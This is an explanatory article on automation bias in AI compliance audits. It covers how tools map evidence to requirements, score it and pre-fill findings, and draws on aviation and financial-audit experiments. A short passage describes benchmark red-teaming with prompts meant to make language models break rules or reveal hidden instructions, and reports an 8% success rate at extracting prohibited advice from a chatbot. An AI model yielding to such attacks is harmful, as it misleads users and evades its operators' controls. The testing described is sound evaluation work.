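# Automation bias in AI audits: when compliance tools sort, score and summarise the evidence before a human judges it

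## Compliance tools, conformity judgments and automation bias

In an AI audit, an AI auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation that makes or runs it, against stated requirements. These may come from a technical standard, a contract or a law such as the European Union's AI Act. The audit ends in a conformity judgment, the conclusion that the system or organisation does or does not meet a requirement. A named person signs the judgment and so takes responsibility for it.

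Compliance tools now handle much of the work before an auditor signs a conformity judgment. They gather evidence, link it to requirements, score it or draft findings, so the auditor works from evidence that software has already selected or processed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when contrary evidence is available. An auditor with this bias may sign a judgment that the software has in effect already made. Researchers have studied the bias for decades in cockpits and hospitals but hardly at all in AI audits, so most claims about its effect on auditors rely on evidence from other fields.

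The tools spread first in related kinds of audit. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools*, reported one startup's claim that more than 50 public companies use its software for the financial controls required by the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Dozens of vendors sell such tools in data security, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

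### From a log file to a signature

In this illustrative example, a company sells a hiring system that ranks job applications, and one requirement is that the system keep adequate logs. The EU AI Act has a requirement of this kind for systems it classes as high-risk. The table traces the evidence from the system to the signature.

| Step | What happens to the logging evidence | Choices made by then |
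|---|---|---|
| Raw records | The hiring system writes an entry for each application it ranks | Engineers chose which events to record and how long to keep them |
| Collection | The compliance tool connects to the log store and copies its settings and some sample entries | Someone set the date range, the servers covered and the size of the sample |
| Mapping | The tool attaches the copies to the requirement "adequate logs" | Someone turned "adequate" into a test that a program can run, such as storage for at least 180 days |
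| Score | The tool marks the requirement 95 out of 100 | The vendor set the weights and the pass mark |
| Draft verdict | The tool produces the sentence "Logging is in place; no exceptions noted" | The vendor's template, or a language model, fixed what the sentence leaves out |
| Sign-off | The auditor reads, checks as much as seems necessary, and signs | |

Suppose the logs record every ranking but omit the version of the model that produced it. Nobody could then reconstruct why a rejected applicant scored low. An auditor who read the raw entries to try to explain a score might well notice the gap. But the 180-day test would still pass, the score would be high, and the draft sentence would be true but incomplete. Someone would have made the error at the mapping step, which looks like clerical work but involves deciding what "adequate" means.

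Collecting evidence with software has advantages. Accountants quoted by the Journal of Accountancy say that a tool can pull evidence straight from a client's systems into one live dashboard, replacing the dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets that clients used to send. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) says that the evidence an auditor receives is often six months old. It proposes generating evidence automatically while a model trains, and reports a test on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. This evidence is current, but it contains only what somebody specified beforehand, so an auditor who relies on it alone will miss faults that nobody thought to specify.

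At the mapping step, tools are attractive because they let companies reuse the same evidence for several standards. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a single collection run that supplies evidence for five sets of requirements, including the AI Act, the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US health-privacy law HIPAA. *AspisAI* (2026) lets a language model propose links between standards, then uses fixed rules to check that both requirements exist, that the type of link is permitted, and that the link agrees with references published by the US standards institute NIST. Such rules will stop an invented requirement, but they do not test whether a particular company's logs are adequate.

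Reusing an answer also multiplies any mistake in it. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *The Amplifier Effect*, examined the code of two EU-funded compliance platforms for small firms. Each platform copies a user's answer and its supporting document onto every linked question. They estimate that one answer becomes about ten compliance claims for a firm working under four frameworks, with an average of three cross-framework links per question. They derived that figure from the platforms' design, not from watching users, but the logic is hard to fault. If the document covers only one of a firm's three products, all ten claims have the same gap.

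Of a compliance tool's outputs, the draft verdict is closest to the auditor's own judgment, and a dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to separate the two. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance start-up, of fabricating evidence and generating audit conclusions in advance. Corporate Compliance Insights summarised the accusers' claim that 493 of the 494 security reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve denies the claims. It says that it issues no reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Fabrication, if it happened, is a different fault from automation bias, but Delve's answer depends on the auditors having judged independently, which their signatures alone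 cannot show.

The audited company is usually the tool vendor's customer, and it helps make most of the choices in the table's right-hand column. *SOC engagements*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a tool provider as a vendor whose software helps a company design, operate and monitor its safeguards and also supports the reporting on them. The same software can therefore help run a safeguard and supply the evidence that it works.

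### What the auditor concludes, in three regimes

Under the EU AI Act, conformity assessment means demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. *Article 43* provides two procedures. In the internal-control procedure, set out in *Annex VI*, the provider (the company that places the system on the market) checks its own quality management and technical documentation. In the other, a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has designated) assesses both.

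The EU AI Act (2024) prescribes internal control, with no notified body, for hiring systems and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of its high-risk list. VDE, a German technical association, explains that biometric systems, point 1 of the list, can follow the same procedure if the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. In the logging example, the person who judges conformity will therefore often work for the company that built the system or for a consultant it hired. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed these duties but not removed them.

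SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) is an American scheme for companies that handle other companies' data. A certified public accountant examines the company's controls and gives an opinion on whether they are suitably designed and operate effectively. Tool vendors often promise "compliance", a word that SOC 2 examinations never use, as the Journal of Accountancy points out. Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they cannot give the opinion themselves, though some refer customers to firms that can. AICPA & CIMA's *Effect of the use of software tools on SOC 2® examinations* (2026) describes the tools as a way for companies to prepare for and undergo the examination more efficiently. A company that sells its hiring system as an online service might well need a SOC 2 report. The logs would count as a security control in that report, but the opinion would not cover whether the system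 ranks applicants properly.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if the management system meets the standard. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI and does not approve any single product. A certified organisation could have a hiring system with poor logs if the auditor is satisfied that the organisation has a working process for finding and correcting such faults.

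One log file can serve as evidence in all three regimes, but the auditor uses it to judge something different in each: whether a product meets a legal requirement, whether a safeguard works, or whether a management process is in place. A tool that maps the file to all three and marks them all as met does not make these distinctions, so the auditor has to make them.

### Automation bias and the flight simulator

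People who rely on an automated aid can make a commission error, by following its wrong advice, or an omission error, by missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. An auditor would make a commission error by signing a finding that the tool drafted wrongly, and an omission error by overlooking the missing model versions because the tool showed no warning for the logging requirement.

The classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The numbers below come from Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on an experiment of the same design. Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. Over eight trials they had to respond to 100 events,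 such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while the unaided students, who never had prompts, missed 0.18 of the same six. The catch rate on tool misses, which is the share of problems missed by the tool that the human finds, was therefore about 59% for the aided group and 97% for the unaided group. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, but the reported means give 59%.) Commission errors were more common still. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges in front of them were correct, and nearly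 a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and unaided students to 83.68. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which fits the results for unprompted events but not the total score. In an audit, a tool can raise the number of correct verdicts while making the auditor worse at finding the problems the tool misses.

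The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, putting its reliability at about 81% when it was 94%. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a 2024 review of AI in government by Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, found that officials with misgivings about an algorithm also sometimes used it anyway. An auditor's stated scepticism is therefore weak evidence that they check the tool's output independently. Adding a second person may not help much either. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone.

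Students reacting within seconds are a poor model of professionals who have days to reach a conclusion and could lose their licence. The most useful way to connect the two settings is to explain why the errors happen. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and attributes the errors largely to attention. People with several tasks and a mostly reliable aid shift their attention from the raw information to their other tasks. Some look at the contrary reading but fail to take it in. On this account, people can show the bias without being lazy or blindly trusting the aid, and experts are susceptible too. Zerilli and colleagues likewise report that it affects experts as much as novices. An auditor with two hundred requirements to cover in a fixed number of hours is in a similar position, though flight-simulator experiments cannot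 establish the size of the effect in audits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, citing evidence from medical diagnosis among other fields. It highlights a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held favourable attitudes towards AI. The finding about effort carries over naturally to audits, since accepting a tool's rating may take one click while overturning it means opening the logs and writing a justification. The report adds that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. Auditors are more accountable than most annotators, which is a reason to expect less bias among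 them.

People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, by giving an automated output less weight than its accuracy deserves. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats this as a separate bias and notes that the Act's article on human oversight names only automation bias.

### Measuring who made the judgment

In UK administrative law, an official who holds a power to decide must exercise it themselves. Zerilli and colleagues argue that an official who relies uncritically on an algorithm probably breaches this principle, even if the decision carries the official's name. Most AI auditors are not public officials, but they too can sign a judgment without making it, and two measurements can help show whether this has happened.

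An experiment can measure automation bias by holding the evidence fixed, changing the tool's output and counting how often the verdict changes. Auditors receive the same logs twice, once with a pass from the tool and once with a fail. If they decide from the logs, their verdicts should rarely change. Even careful people sometimes reach a different verdict on a second reading, so the experiment also needs a control in which auditors see the same logs and the same output twice. In a hypothetical example, if 30% of verdicts change when the output changes and 5% change when it stays the same, the output accounts for 25 percentage points.

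A changed verdict is not always a mistake, because a reliable tool's output is itself evidence, and a sensible auditor gives it some weight in an ambiguous case. The number of changed verdicts is the strongest evidence of automation bias where the raw records settle the matter by themselves, as the gauges did in the flight task. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that anyone could easily prove automation bias in a given case, partly because the unbiased outcome of many oversight decisions is so hard to identify. Counting changed verdicts avoids that difficulty because nobody has to know the correct verdict.

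The result depends heavily on what the experimenter holds fixed. If every auditor sees the same package of evidence assembled by the tool, an auditor might never change a verdict but still have no chance of noticing the missing model versions, because the package left them out. To test the earlier steps of the chain as well, the experimenter can hold the raw logs fixed and let the whole package vary.

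The other measurement asks how many problems the auditor and the tool find together. Let *s* be the share of problems that the tool flags and *r* the auditor's catch rate on tool misses. If the auditor confirms every correct flag, then

joint detection = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*

In a hypothetical audit, a company makes 1,000 compliance claims, of which 50 are false. The tool flags 40 of the 50 and nothing else, so *s* = 0.8. An auditor with *r* = 0.8 finds 8 of the remaining 10, bringing the total found to 48. An auditor with *r* = 0.1 finds only one, bringing the total to 41. Yet their overall accuracy is similar, with 998 of the 1,000 claims judged correctly in the first case and 991 in the second. To know what the human contributes, an evaluator has to measure *r* directly, by planting problems that the tool is known to miss.

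The pair can do worse than the auditor would alone. If an unaided auditor finds a share *u* of the problems, this happens when *r* is below (*u* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). If the unaided auditor would have found 45 of the 50 false claims, then *u* = 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, so an auditor with *r* = 0.1 would have done better without the tool. If the unaided auditor would have found only 40, the pair's total of 41 is a slight improvement. The formula also assumes that the auditor accepts correct flags. With *r* = 0.1, an auditor who dismissed ten of the 40 correct flags out of distrust would bring the total down to 31.

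A low *r* does not by itself prove bias. One in 20 of all the claims was false, but only one in 96 of the 960 that the tool left unflagged is false. An auditor who picks unflagged claims at random and judges each one correctly has to check 768 to find eight of the ten remaining problems. The same auditor with time for only 96 can expect to find one, which gives *r* = 0.1 without any lapse of attention. To tell a biased auditor from one who is short of time, an experimenter also has to record which claims the auditor opened.

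## Automated mapping of evidence to requirements

Control mapping means linking a safeguard, or a piece of evidence about it, to the requirements that it supposedly satisfies. In the logging example, this step hid the fact that model versions were missing. Many tools also store links between the requirements of different laws and standards.

### How a tool makes the links

A worked example in *AspisAI* contains both kinds of link. One rule has three conditions: the company has approved an access policy, it uses multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password), and this login covers at least 90% of its target. The simulated company meets all three, with reported coverage of 95%. The framework links the rule to one requirement in each of ISO/IEC 27001 (an information-security standard), NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the British scheme Cyber Essentials. A single check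 therefore produces three "compliant" verdicts, each with its own clause reference.

Somebody had to choose the conditions, the 90% threshold and the three requirements that belong together. Deciding which requirements belong together is harder than it looks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the Act's requirement for a description of a system and its intended purpose to three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, among other standards. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so a document that satisfies those clauses may not contain enough information about the product.

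Requirements from different sources rarely match one to one. Farinha (2026), in *AppSec Core*, notes that a single item in a standard for testing applications can correspond to part of a task in a development framework, a safeguard in another list and the fix for several known weaknesses. Farinha first tried to compare a security manual with each outside source in turn, but this failed because every source divides the work into different units. Farinha then wrote a common model, which initially had 234 elements, and compared the manual and the sources with that.

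Companies accept these difficulties because mapping saves a lot of duplicate work. Without it, staff answer much the same question for every framework, and two people may answer it differently. A fixed rule gives the same result on the same evidence every time. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a small study with 10 interviews and 15 survey responses, found that practitioners saw promise in language-model tools that link obligations to requirements and organise evidence, but had strong concerns about full automation.

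Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, wrote 43 automatic checks for the AI Act's technical requirements and compared them with a manual expert audit of two systems. On an advisory chatbot, the checks reproduced all eight of the manual audit's findings in 18 hours instead of 72. On a generator of marketing texts, they reproduced all four. One check compared the chatbot's document collection with the version the company had last assessed, and detected a rebuild that had triggered no new assessment. Three such rebuilds in six weeks raised the chatbot's rate of invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1%. The company audited the chatbot by hand only once a quarter, so a check that runs at every change has an advantage here.

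Human reviewers spent 14 of the 18 hours on failures that the checks had flagged. This is a sensible use of time if the checks flag everything that matters. The comparison cannot show whether they do, because it counts only problems that the manual audit found. It does not report how often reviewers caught problems that the tool missed, or estimate how many problems both methods overlooked.

### Wrong links, narrow evidence and missing links

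A mapping can fail by linking evidence to the wrong requirement, linking evidence that covers only part of a requirement, or leaving a requirement with no linked evidence.

Wrong links are the easiest to measure, because a researcher can compare a tool's links with an expert's. *AspisAI* asserted seven links between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 27001, and four matched NIST's own exactly. The other three pointed to a different control in the same ISO family, which the paper does not count as an error. An auditor might, since neighbouring controls can have different requirements. In car security, *When to Trust the Map* (2026) tested a system that links known vulnerabilities to attack techniques and accepts its highest-confidence links without human review. Of the accepted links, 87.8% were right. That rate may not apply to AI audits, but when any tool accepts links automatically, no reviewer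 is due to check them for errors.

Narrow evidence is harder to spot because it is relevant to the requirement. Log settings, for example, help show whether logs are adequate but are not enough to prove it. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on compliance assessment, found a similar gap in its sample documentation, which often failed to provide for logging an AI system's intermediate decision steps. A tool that checks only whether logs exist would pass such a system. The evidence may also be only an assertion. *AspisAI* accepts a declared value without proof, so a company that enters 95% passes the login rule whatever the true figure is.

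When a link is missing, the reviewer has nothing to check. Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Classifier or Prompt* with a fictional taxi app expanding into the European Union. One of its software requirements is that the app collects users' personal information. This requirement should be linked to two provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, one on collecting data directly from people and one on asking for their consent. The requirement doesn't mention consent, so a tool that works from the text may link it only to the first provision. The company could then launch the app without asking for consent, and its compliance file would have no visible gap.

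They also tested how often this happens by using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to link software requirements to 26 GDPR provisions. It found 84% of the true links on average, and an analyst would need to check only about 9.5% of the provisions. The other 16% of true links are among the provisions the analyst no longer reads. A newer model would probably miss fewer, but the analyst would still have no reason to look where the tool suggested nothing. Performance on one law is also a poor guide to performance on another. Their other tool, a smaller text classifier, had beaten its competitors on a set of ten US health-privacy provisions but found only about 15% of the true links to the GDPR.

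Designers can reduce missed links by letting the tool suggest more, but it will also suggest more wrong ones. *TraceLLM* (2026) defends this trade-off for a similar tool, arguing that missed links can hide missed compliance obligations, while human analysts can discard false suggestions. In the GDPR test, the reported averages imply that roughly three in ten suggestions were correct, so the approach depends on people being good at telling true links from false ones.

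The evidence on whether human review improves automated mappings is discouraging, though it is old and comes from software engineering. Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar (2018), in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, summarise experiments in which analysts corrected machine-made lists of links between software documents. Analysts who received poor lists improved them considerably, but those who received accurate lists tended to make them worse, both by adding false links and by removing true ones. This is not clear evidence of automation bias, because reviewers who made mistakes at a constant rate would produce the same pattern. A nearly perfect list gives them few errors to correct and many correct decisions to undo. An audit firm that buys a more accurate mapping tool may therefore not get a more accurate mapping after review.

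### From one answer to ten claims

On the two EU-funded platforms that Kekatos and colleagues examined, the copying of answers has four parts:

1. **Linked questions.** The platform stores links between questions on similar subjects and follows them in chains. If question A has a link to B, and B has a link to C, all three belong to one group.
2. **Copied answers.** When a user saves an answer to one question, the platform writes the same answer to every question in the group, across all of the company's open assessments.
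3. **Copied evidence.** The platform attaches the user's supporting document to each of the copied answers.
4. **AI-suggested links.** A language model proposes further links. Each one that a user accepts can enlarge a group, so later answers spread further.

The user's only action in this chain is to save one answer. A line under the question lists the other assessments that share it, but nobody has to confirm the copies one by one. Users also cannot easily tell an AI-suggested link from one that a person wrote.

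Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims that rest on one answer as

A ≈ 1 + k(F − 1)

where F is the number of frameworks the company works under and k is the mean number of links from a question to questions in other frameworks. Their figure of ten claims comes from F = 4 and k = 3, since 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. They put k between 2 and 5 for question sets built around the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Across four frameworks, that range gives between 7 and 16 claims per answer.

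They call the formula an upper bound because a platform in use may have fewer links than they assume. But the platforms follow chains of links, so the number of questions an answer reaches also depends on the length of the chains and can exceed the bound. Suppose eight questions from three frameworks form a single chain, each linked only to its neighbours. The questions have 1.75 links on average, so the formula gives 4.5 claims, but one answer would reach all eight questions.

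In their worked example, a small company faces four linked questions about software vulnerabilities:

- Does the risk assessment cover known vulnerabilities? (Cyber Resilience Act)
- Does the company manage technical vulnerabilities? (ISO/IEC 27001)
- Does it have measures for handling and disclosing vulnerabilities? (NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive)
- Are its products free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on the market? (Cyber Resilience Act)

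An employee answers yes to the first of four questions and attaches a vulnerability scan report. The platform then fills in "yes" for the other three and attaches the same report to each. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers rest on evidence about that component alone.

The example has a second fault, which a complete scan would not fix. A report that lists twenty exploitable vulnerabilities is good evidence that the company looks for them, which supports a yes to the first question, but it is also good evidence that the answer to the last question is no. Each neighbouring pair of questions is similar enough to justify a link, but the first and last are about different things. An auditor would probably see the contradiction if they opened the report while reading the fourth claim, but they might well not open it again if they had already accepted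 it for the first.

Kekatos and colleagues then rated thirteen tools' exposure to this problem by scoring six features, including how much of the evidence comes from automatic monitoring, how finely users sign off answers, and whether the tool reveals contradictions between answers and monitoring data. Large enterprise suites such as ServiceNow scored highest, helped by extensive monitoring and mature sign-off procedures. Drata and Vanta, two popular products for automating compliance, also scored "moderate" overall. The two EU-funded platforms scored lowest, which the researchers attribute to a deliberate choice to save small firms work.

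These ratings assess the tools' design and include no data on users. The researchers work on the two EU-funded platforms and inspected their code, but they judged the other eleven tools from public material without trying them. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how much they knew about each product. The overall score also averages in features that have little to do with mapping, such as whether a company measures the effects of staff training. Automatic monitoring, the enterprise suites' main advantage, works well for technical safeguards but poorly for organisational ones such as training and governance.

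To find out what users do, Kekatos and colleagues propose five measurements, which nobody has yet carried out:

- the share of favourable answers to questions that no monitoring data can confirm
- the time users spend on each answer
- the number of answers that rest on the same document
- the difference between answers given with and without AI help
- the change in the AI assistant's answers when its instructions tell it to favour the company

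One of the platforms has 43 client firms and 109 users, enough for a first look. Counting the answers per document would test the formula most directly. The other figures need careful interpretation, because a high share of favourable answers may be accurate, and a short answering time is not very informative if the platform wrote the answer. None of the five figures compares a copied answer with the facts, so they could show how far answers spread but not how many of the resulting claims are false. Kekatos and colleagues also recommend that a person individually confirm certain copied answers, such as those that would overwrite an earlier answer.

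### Requirements that compliance checkers leave out

Before a company can map evidence to requirements, it needs a list of the requirements that apply. Many small firms get one from a free online checker. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined twelve of these tools, chosen partly for their popularity. Most are questionnaires, while others are chatbots or programs that analyse documents and test results. The table shows how many tools cover each part of the Act.

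| Part of the AI Act | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) and high-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 each |
| Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, information for deployers, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13, 14) | 5 each |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 4 each |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) and registration (Article 49) | 3 each |

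With most tools, the maker of a hiring system can therefore learn that its product is high-risk. Only four of the twelve cover the record-keeping duty in the logging example, and none of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers it. This is partly because several tools are intended only to classify a system, and partly because it is easier to ask whether a product screens job applicants than to establish whether its logs are adequate. But a company that builds its compliance file from a tool's list may leave out logging, and an auditor who works through that file requirement by requirement will not notice the omission.

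The checkers make mapping errors even in the part of the Act they cover well. The Act prohibits certain uses of real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. One checker's question mentions only "real-time biometric identification", and any system with that feature is classed as prohibited. Another checker includes the missing qualifications in its question. None of the twelve checkers tests whether the user's answers are complete or consistent.

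Tao and colleagues also ran six scenarios, one of them a system that screens CVs, through eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedged language such as "may" or "likely", with averages for individual tools ranging from 34% to 92%. The count is based on a list of 213 cue words, so it includes sentences that are rightly cautious because the law itself is conditional. The reports' main weakness is that they often don't identify the missing fact that causes the doubt, so the reader cannot resolve it. Two of the twelve tools also give a compliance score, and its basis is not always clear. Such a score may come from the company's own answers or from matching its documents against a list, without any test of the AI system.

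Newer tools go further and write requirements for a particular product. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested one on an open-source CV-ranking program and a medical-imaging tool. It produced 250 requirements, each with a reference to the provisions it is based on. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37, and a majority judged every one correct and complete.

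These results are limited evidence of the mapping's quality, because the experts rated each requirement only against the provisions that the tool had cited. Nobody assessed whether those were the right provisions or whether others were missing, so a provision that the tool overlooked could not lower any score. The experts were not lawyers, and they saw the tool's output before they rated it, which the researchers acknowledge may have raised the ratings. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV program named specific code files, and no expert opened those files. An auditor who reviews a tool's finished mapping is in much the same position. To find the omissions, somebody has to draw up a separate list from the law and the product, without using the tool's list.

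### Benchmark scores as evidence of compliance

Some tools map legal requirements to tests of the AI model itself. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) developed an early system of this kind for large language models. They started from six ethical principles in the AI Act's preamble and used the Act's articles to derive technical requirements for each. They then matched the requirements to benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring. For example, the principle of technical robustness and safety includes a requirement for resilience to cyberattacks, which is tested with hand-written prompts designed to make a model break its rules or reveal its hidden instructions. Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and simple averages combine these into a score for each requirement, each principle and the model as a whole.

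The twelve models' scores in the original study are now only of historical interest, but the method still matters because it lets readers inspect each step from legal text to score. For a benchmark result to show compliance with a legal requirement, the benchmark would have to measure what the law requires, in the system the law covers, and someone would have to establish what score is enough.

COMPL-AI often fails the first of these conditions, as the paper largely acknowledges. Its privacy benchmark checks whether a model has memorised personal data, but it could not detect memorisation in any of the twelve models, so all of them received a perfect 1. An auditor who relied on that score would be wrongly reassured about any model that had memorised such data. For interpretability, the framework measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, which would not tell a recruiter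 why a candidate ranked low. Human oversight has no benchmark and is left out of the overall score, because the paper concludes that the principle concerns how people deploy a system and imposes no technical requirement on the model. Two hiring systems built on the same model would therefore score the same even if recruiters could overrule the rankings in only one of them.

This last case also fails the second condition, because the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a whole system, including its logs, its interface and the people who supervise it, while COMPL-AI tests only the language model. On the third condition, the Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness but gives no number. Guldimann and colleagues say they cannot translate their scores into conclusions about compliance until concrete standards exist.

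Paul and Nandy propose a way to set the missing pass mark. They take the robustness level the company claims in its technical documentation and subtract the largest drop it declares tolerable. If the result is below a minimum drawn from published benchmarks or a standard, the minimum applies. For example, if a company claims its system resists 95% of attacks and declares a drop of 5 points tolerable, and the minimum is 85%, the pass mark is 90%. Their tool records all three numbers with their sources so an auditor can dispute them, which is a clear improvement on a threshold that is hard to find in a script. But the company controls two of the three numbers, and a company that claimed less in its documentation would face a lower pass mark, down to the minimum.

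A good pass mark also doesn't help if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, so a bad result is usually more informative than a good one. When Paul and Nandy ran 200 attack prompts against the advisory chatbot, 8% of the attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded. An auditor can treat that as a problem without first agreeing on an exact threshold. If every attempt had failed, the auditor would still have to judge whether those 200 prompts were a fair sample of the attacks the chatbot will face.

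## Pre-filled ratings and drafted conclusions

Some compliance tools also fill in the fields that record the auditor's own judgment, with a rating, a finding or a whole draft report. Auditors can change these entries, but people tend to keep what is already there. The best evidence on how often auditors do this, and why, comes from financial audit.

### Why people keep a filled-in answer

An answer that stands unless somebody changes it is a default. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, take three explanations of its pull from economics and psychology and apply them to auditors:

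- **Implied endorsement.** Auditors infer that their firm, which designed the form, finds the existing answer acceptable, at least when they are unsure. In an older experiment that Bonner and Majors cite, people chose which of two texts to read. More of them chose text B when it alone lay on the desk, although they only had to ask for the other, and they were readier to agree that the experimenter wanted them to read it.
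- **Less expected regret.** People expect to regret a mistake less if they merely left it standing than if they made it themselves by changing something.
- **Less effort.** To keep a rating, an auditor needs a few facts that fit it. To change one, the auditor has to read more widely, compare this year with last year, and then choose between, say, a 4 and a 5.

In the logging example, suppose the tool carries over last year's entry, "Adequate; each record includes the model version." The company has since replaced its logging software, and the new records have no version field. An auditor with a blank form could hardly write about this year's logs without looking at them, but an auditor with the filled-in form can finish without opening any records. The copied answers on the two EU-funded platforms are defaults of the same kind.

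Keeping a default differs somewhat from automation bias. A rating copied from last year involves no automated analysis, and the auditor knows it describes the past. A tool's draft finding is supposed to describe this year's evidence, so the auditor has a better reason to keep it if the tool is accurate. Auditors probably also find such a draft harder to reject when the tool is wrong, although the experiments with last year's ratings cannot confirm that.

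### Last year's rating in this year's field

Bonner, Majors and Ritter first tested pre-filled audit forms in *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (2018). Audit staff whose forms contained last year's risk ratings were worse than staff with blank forms at spotting risks that had changed, but better at rating risks that had stayed the same.

Bonner and Majors repeated the experiment with 111 staff auditors, who came from several firms and had 13.9 months' experience on average. Each auditor read about a client's current circumstances, rated 19 risk factors from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and noted the evidence for each rating. Eight of the risks had risen since the previous year, six had fallen and five had not changed. For about half the auditors, the form already contained last year's ratings and evidence, which would stay unless they changed them. The others had a blank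 form. Everyone could consult last year's work in a separate file, so both groups had the same information.

Half of each group also received an extra instruction from their imaginary firm. The table shows the mean number of correct ratings.

| Form | Changed risks moved in the right direction, out of 14 | Unchanged risks given the same rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled | 7.39 | 4.57 |
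| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Pre-filled, with instruction | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, with instruction | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the instruction, auditors with pre-filled forms caught 53% of the changes and those with blank forms caught 70%. For unchanged risks, auditors were correct 91% of the time with pre-filled forms and 63% with blank ones. Auditors who start with a blank form therefore also see changes that are not there more often.

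Which form gives more correct ratings depends on how many of the risks have changed. If those four percentages held for any client, pre-filled forms would do better whenever fewer than about 62% of the risks had changed. In the experiment 74% had, which is surely more than in most repeat audits, so a firm that only counted correct ratings would often conclude that pre-filling improves its work. But missing a risk that has risen can leave a serious problem without adequate testing, while raising an unchanged rating mostly wastes hours. AI systems can also change quickly, and the previous year's rating would be a poor starting point for one rebuilt as often as Paul and Nandy's advisory chatbot.

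Auditors' scores for changed risks varied much more on pre-filled forms (a standard deviation of 3.56) than on blank ones (2.07). Bonner and Majors also asked the auditors about their attitudes. Pre-filling reduced the number of correct ratings, out of 14, by an estimated 3.4 among auditors whose answers showed the least concern for accuracy and by about 0.6, which is too small to distinguish from chance, among those whose answers showed the most. The reduction was also about 3.4 for auditors who thought it acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure, and about 1.1 for those who did not.

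These patterns fit the explanations based on effort and implied endorsement, though the statistical support for endorsement is weak. The researchers found no evidence that regret played a role, but their questions may be the reason. Auditors' answers depended on whether a question was about missed misstatements or wasted hours, not on whether it was about changing a rating or leaving it alone.

About a quarter of the participants answered wrongly when asked whether the form came pre-filled with last year's ratings. The results held after excluding them and those who misremembered the instruction. Still, an audit firm should not assume that its staff will remember which entries on a form they wrote themselves.

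### The instruction that helped

Two general warnings in the 2018 study did not reduce the harm from pre-filling, according to Bonner and Majors. One said that auditors must not rely merely on information from earlier audits and should exercise professional scepticism. The other added an example specific to the task.

The 2025 instruction was more specific, saying that the firm's leadership wanted auditors to "just focus on getting the direction of the risk change correct" and not worry about the exact number. It explained that raising a rating when a risk has risen makes the audit more likely to catch misstatements, and that lowering one when a risk has fallen saves hours. Bonner and Majors designed the instruction to address all three explanations. It removes the firm's apparent approval of leaving ratings alone, gives auditors a possible reason to regret leaving a rating unchanged, and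 saves them the work of choosing between neighbouring numbers.

Auditors with pre-filled forms caught 9.26 changes with the instruction and 7.39 without it. They did about as well on unchanged risks with the instruction as without it, so they were not just changing everything. The instruction also helped auditors with blank forms, by making them less likely to alter ratings that should have stayed the same.

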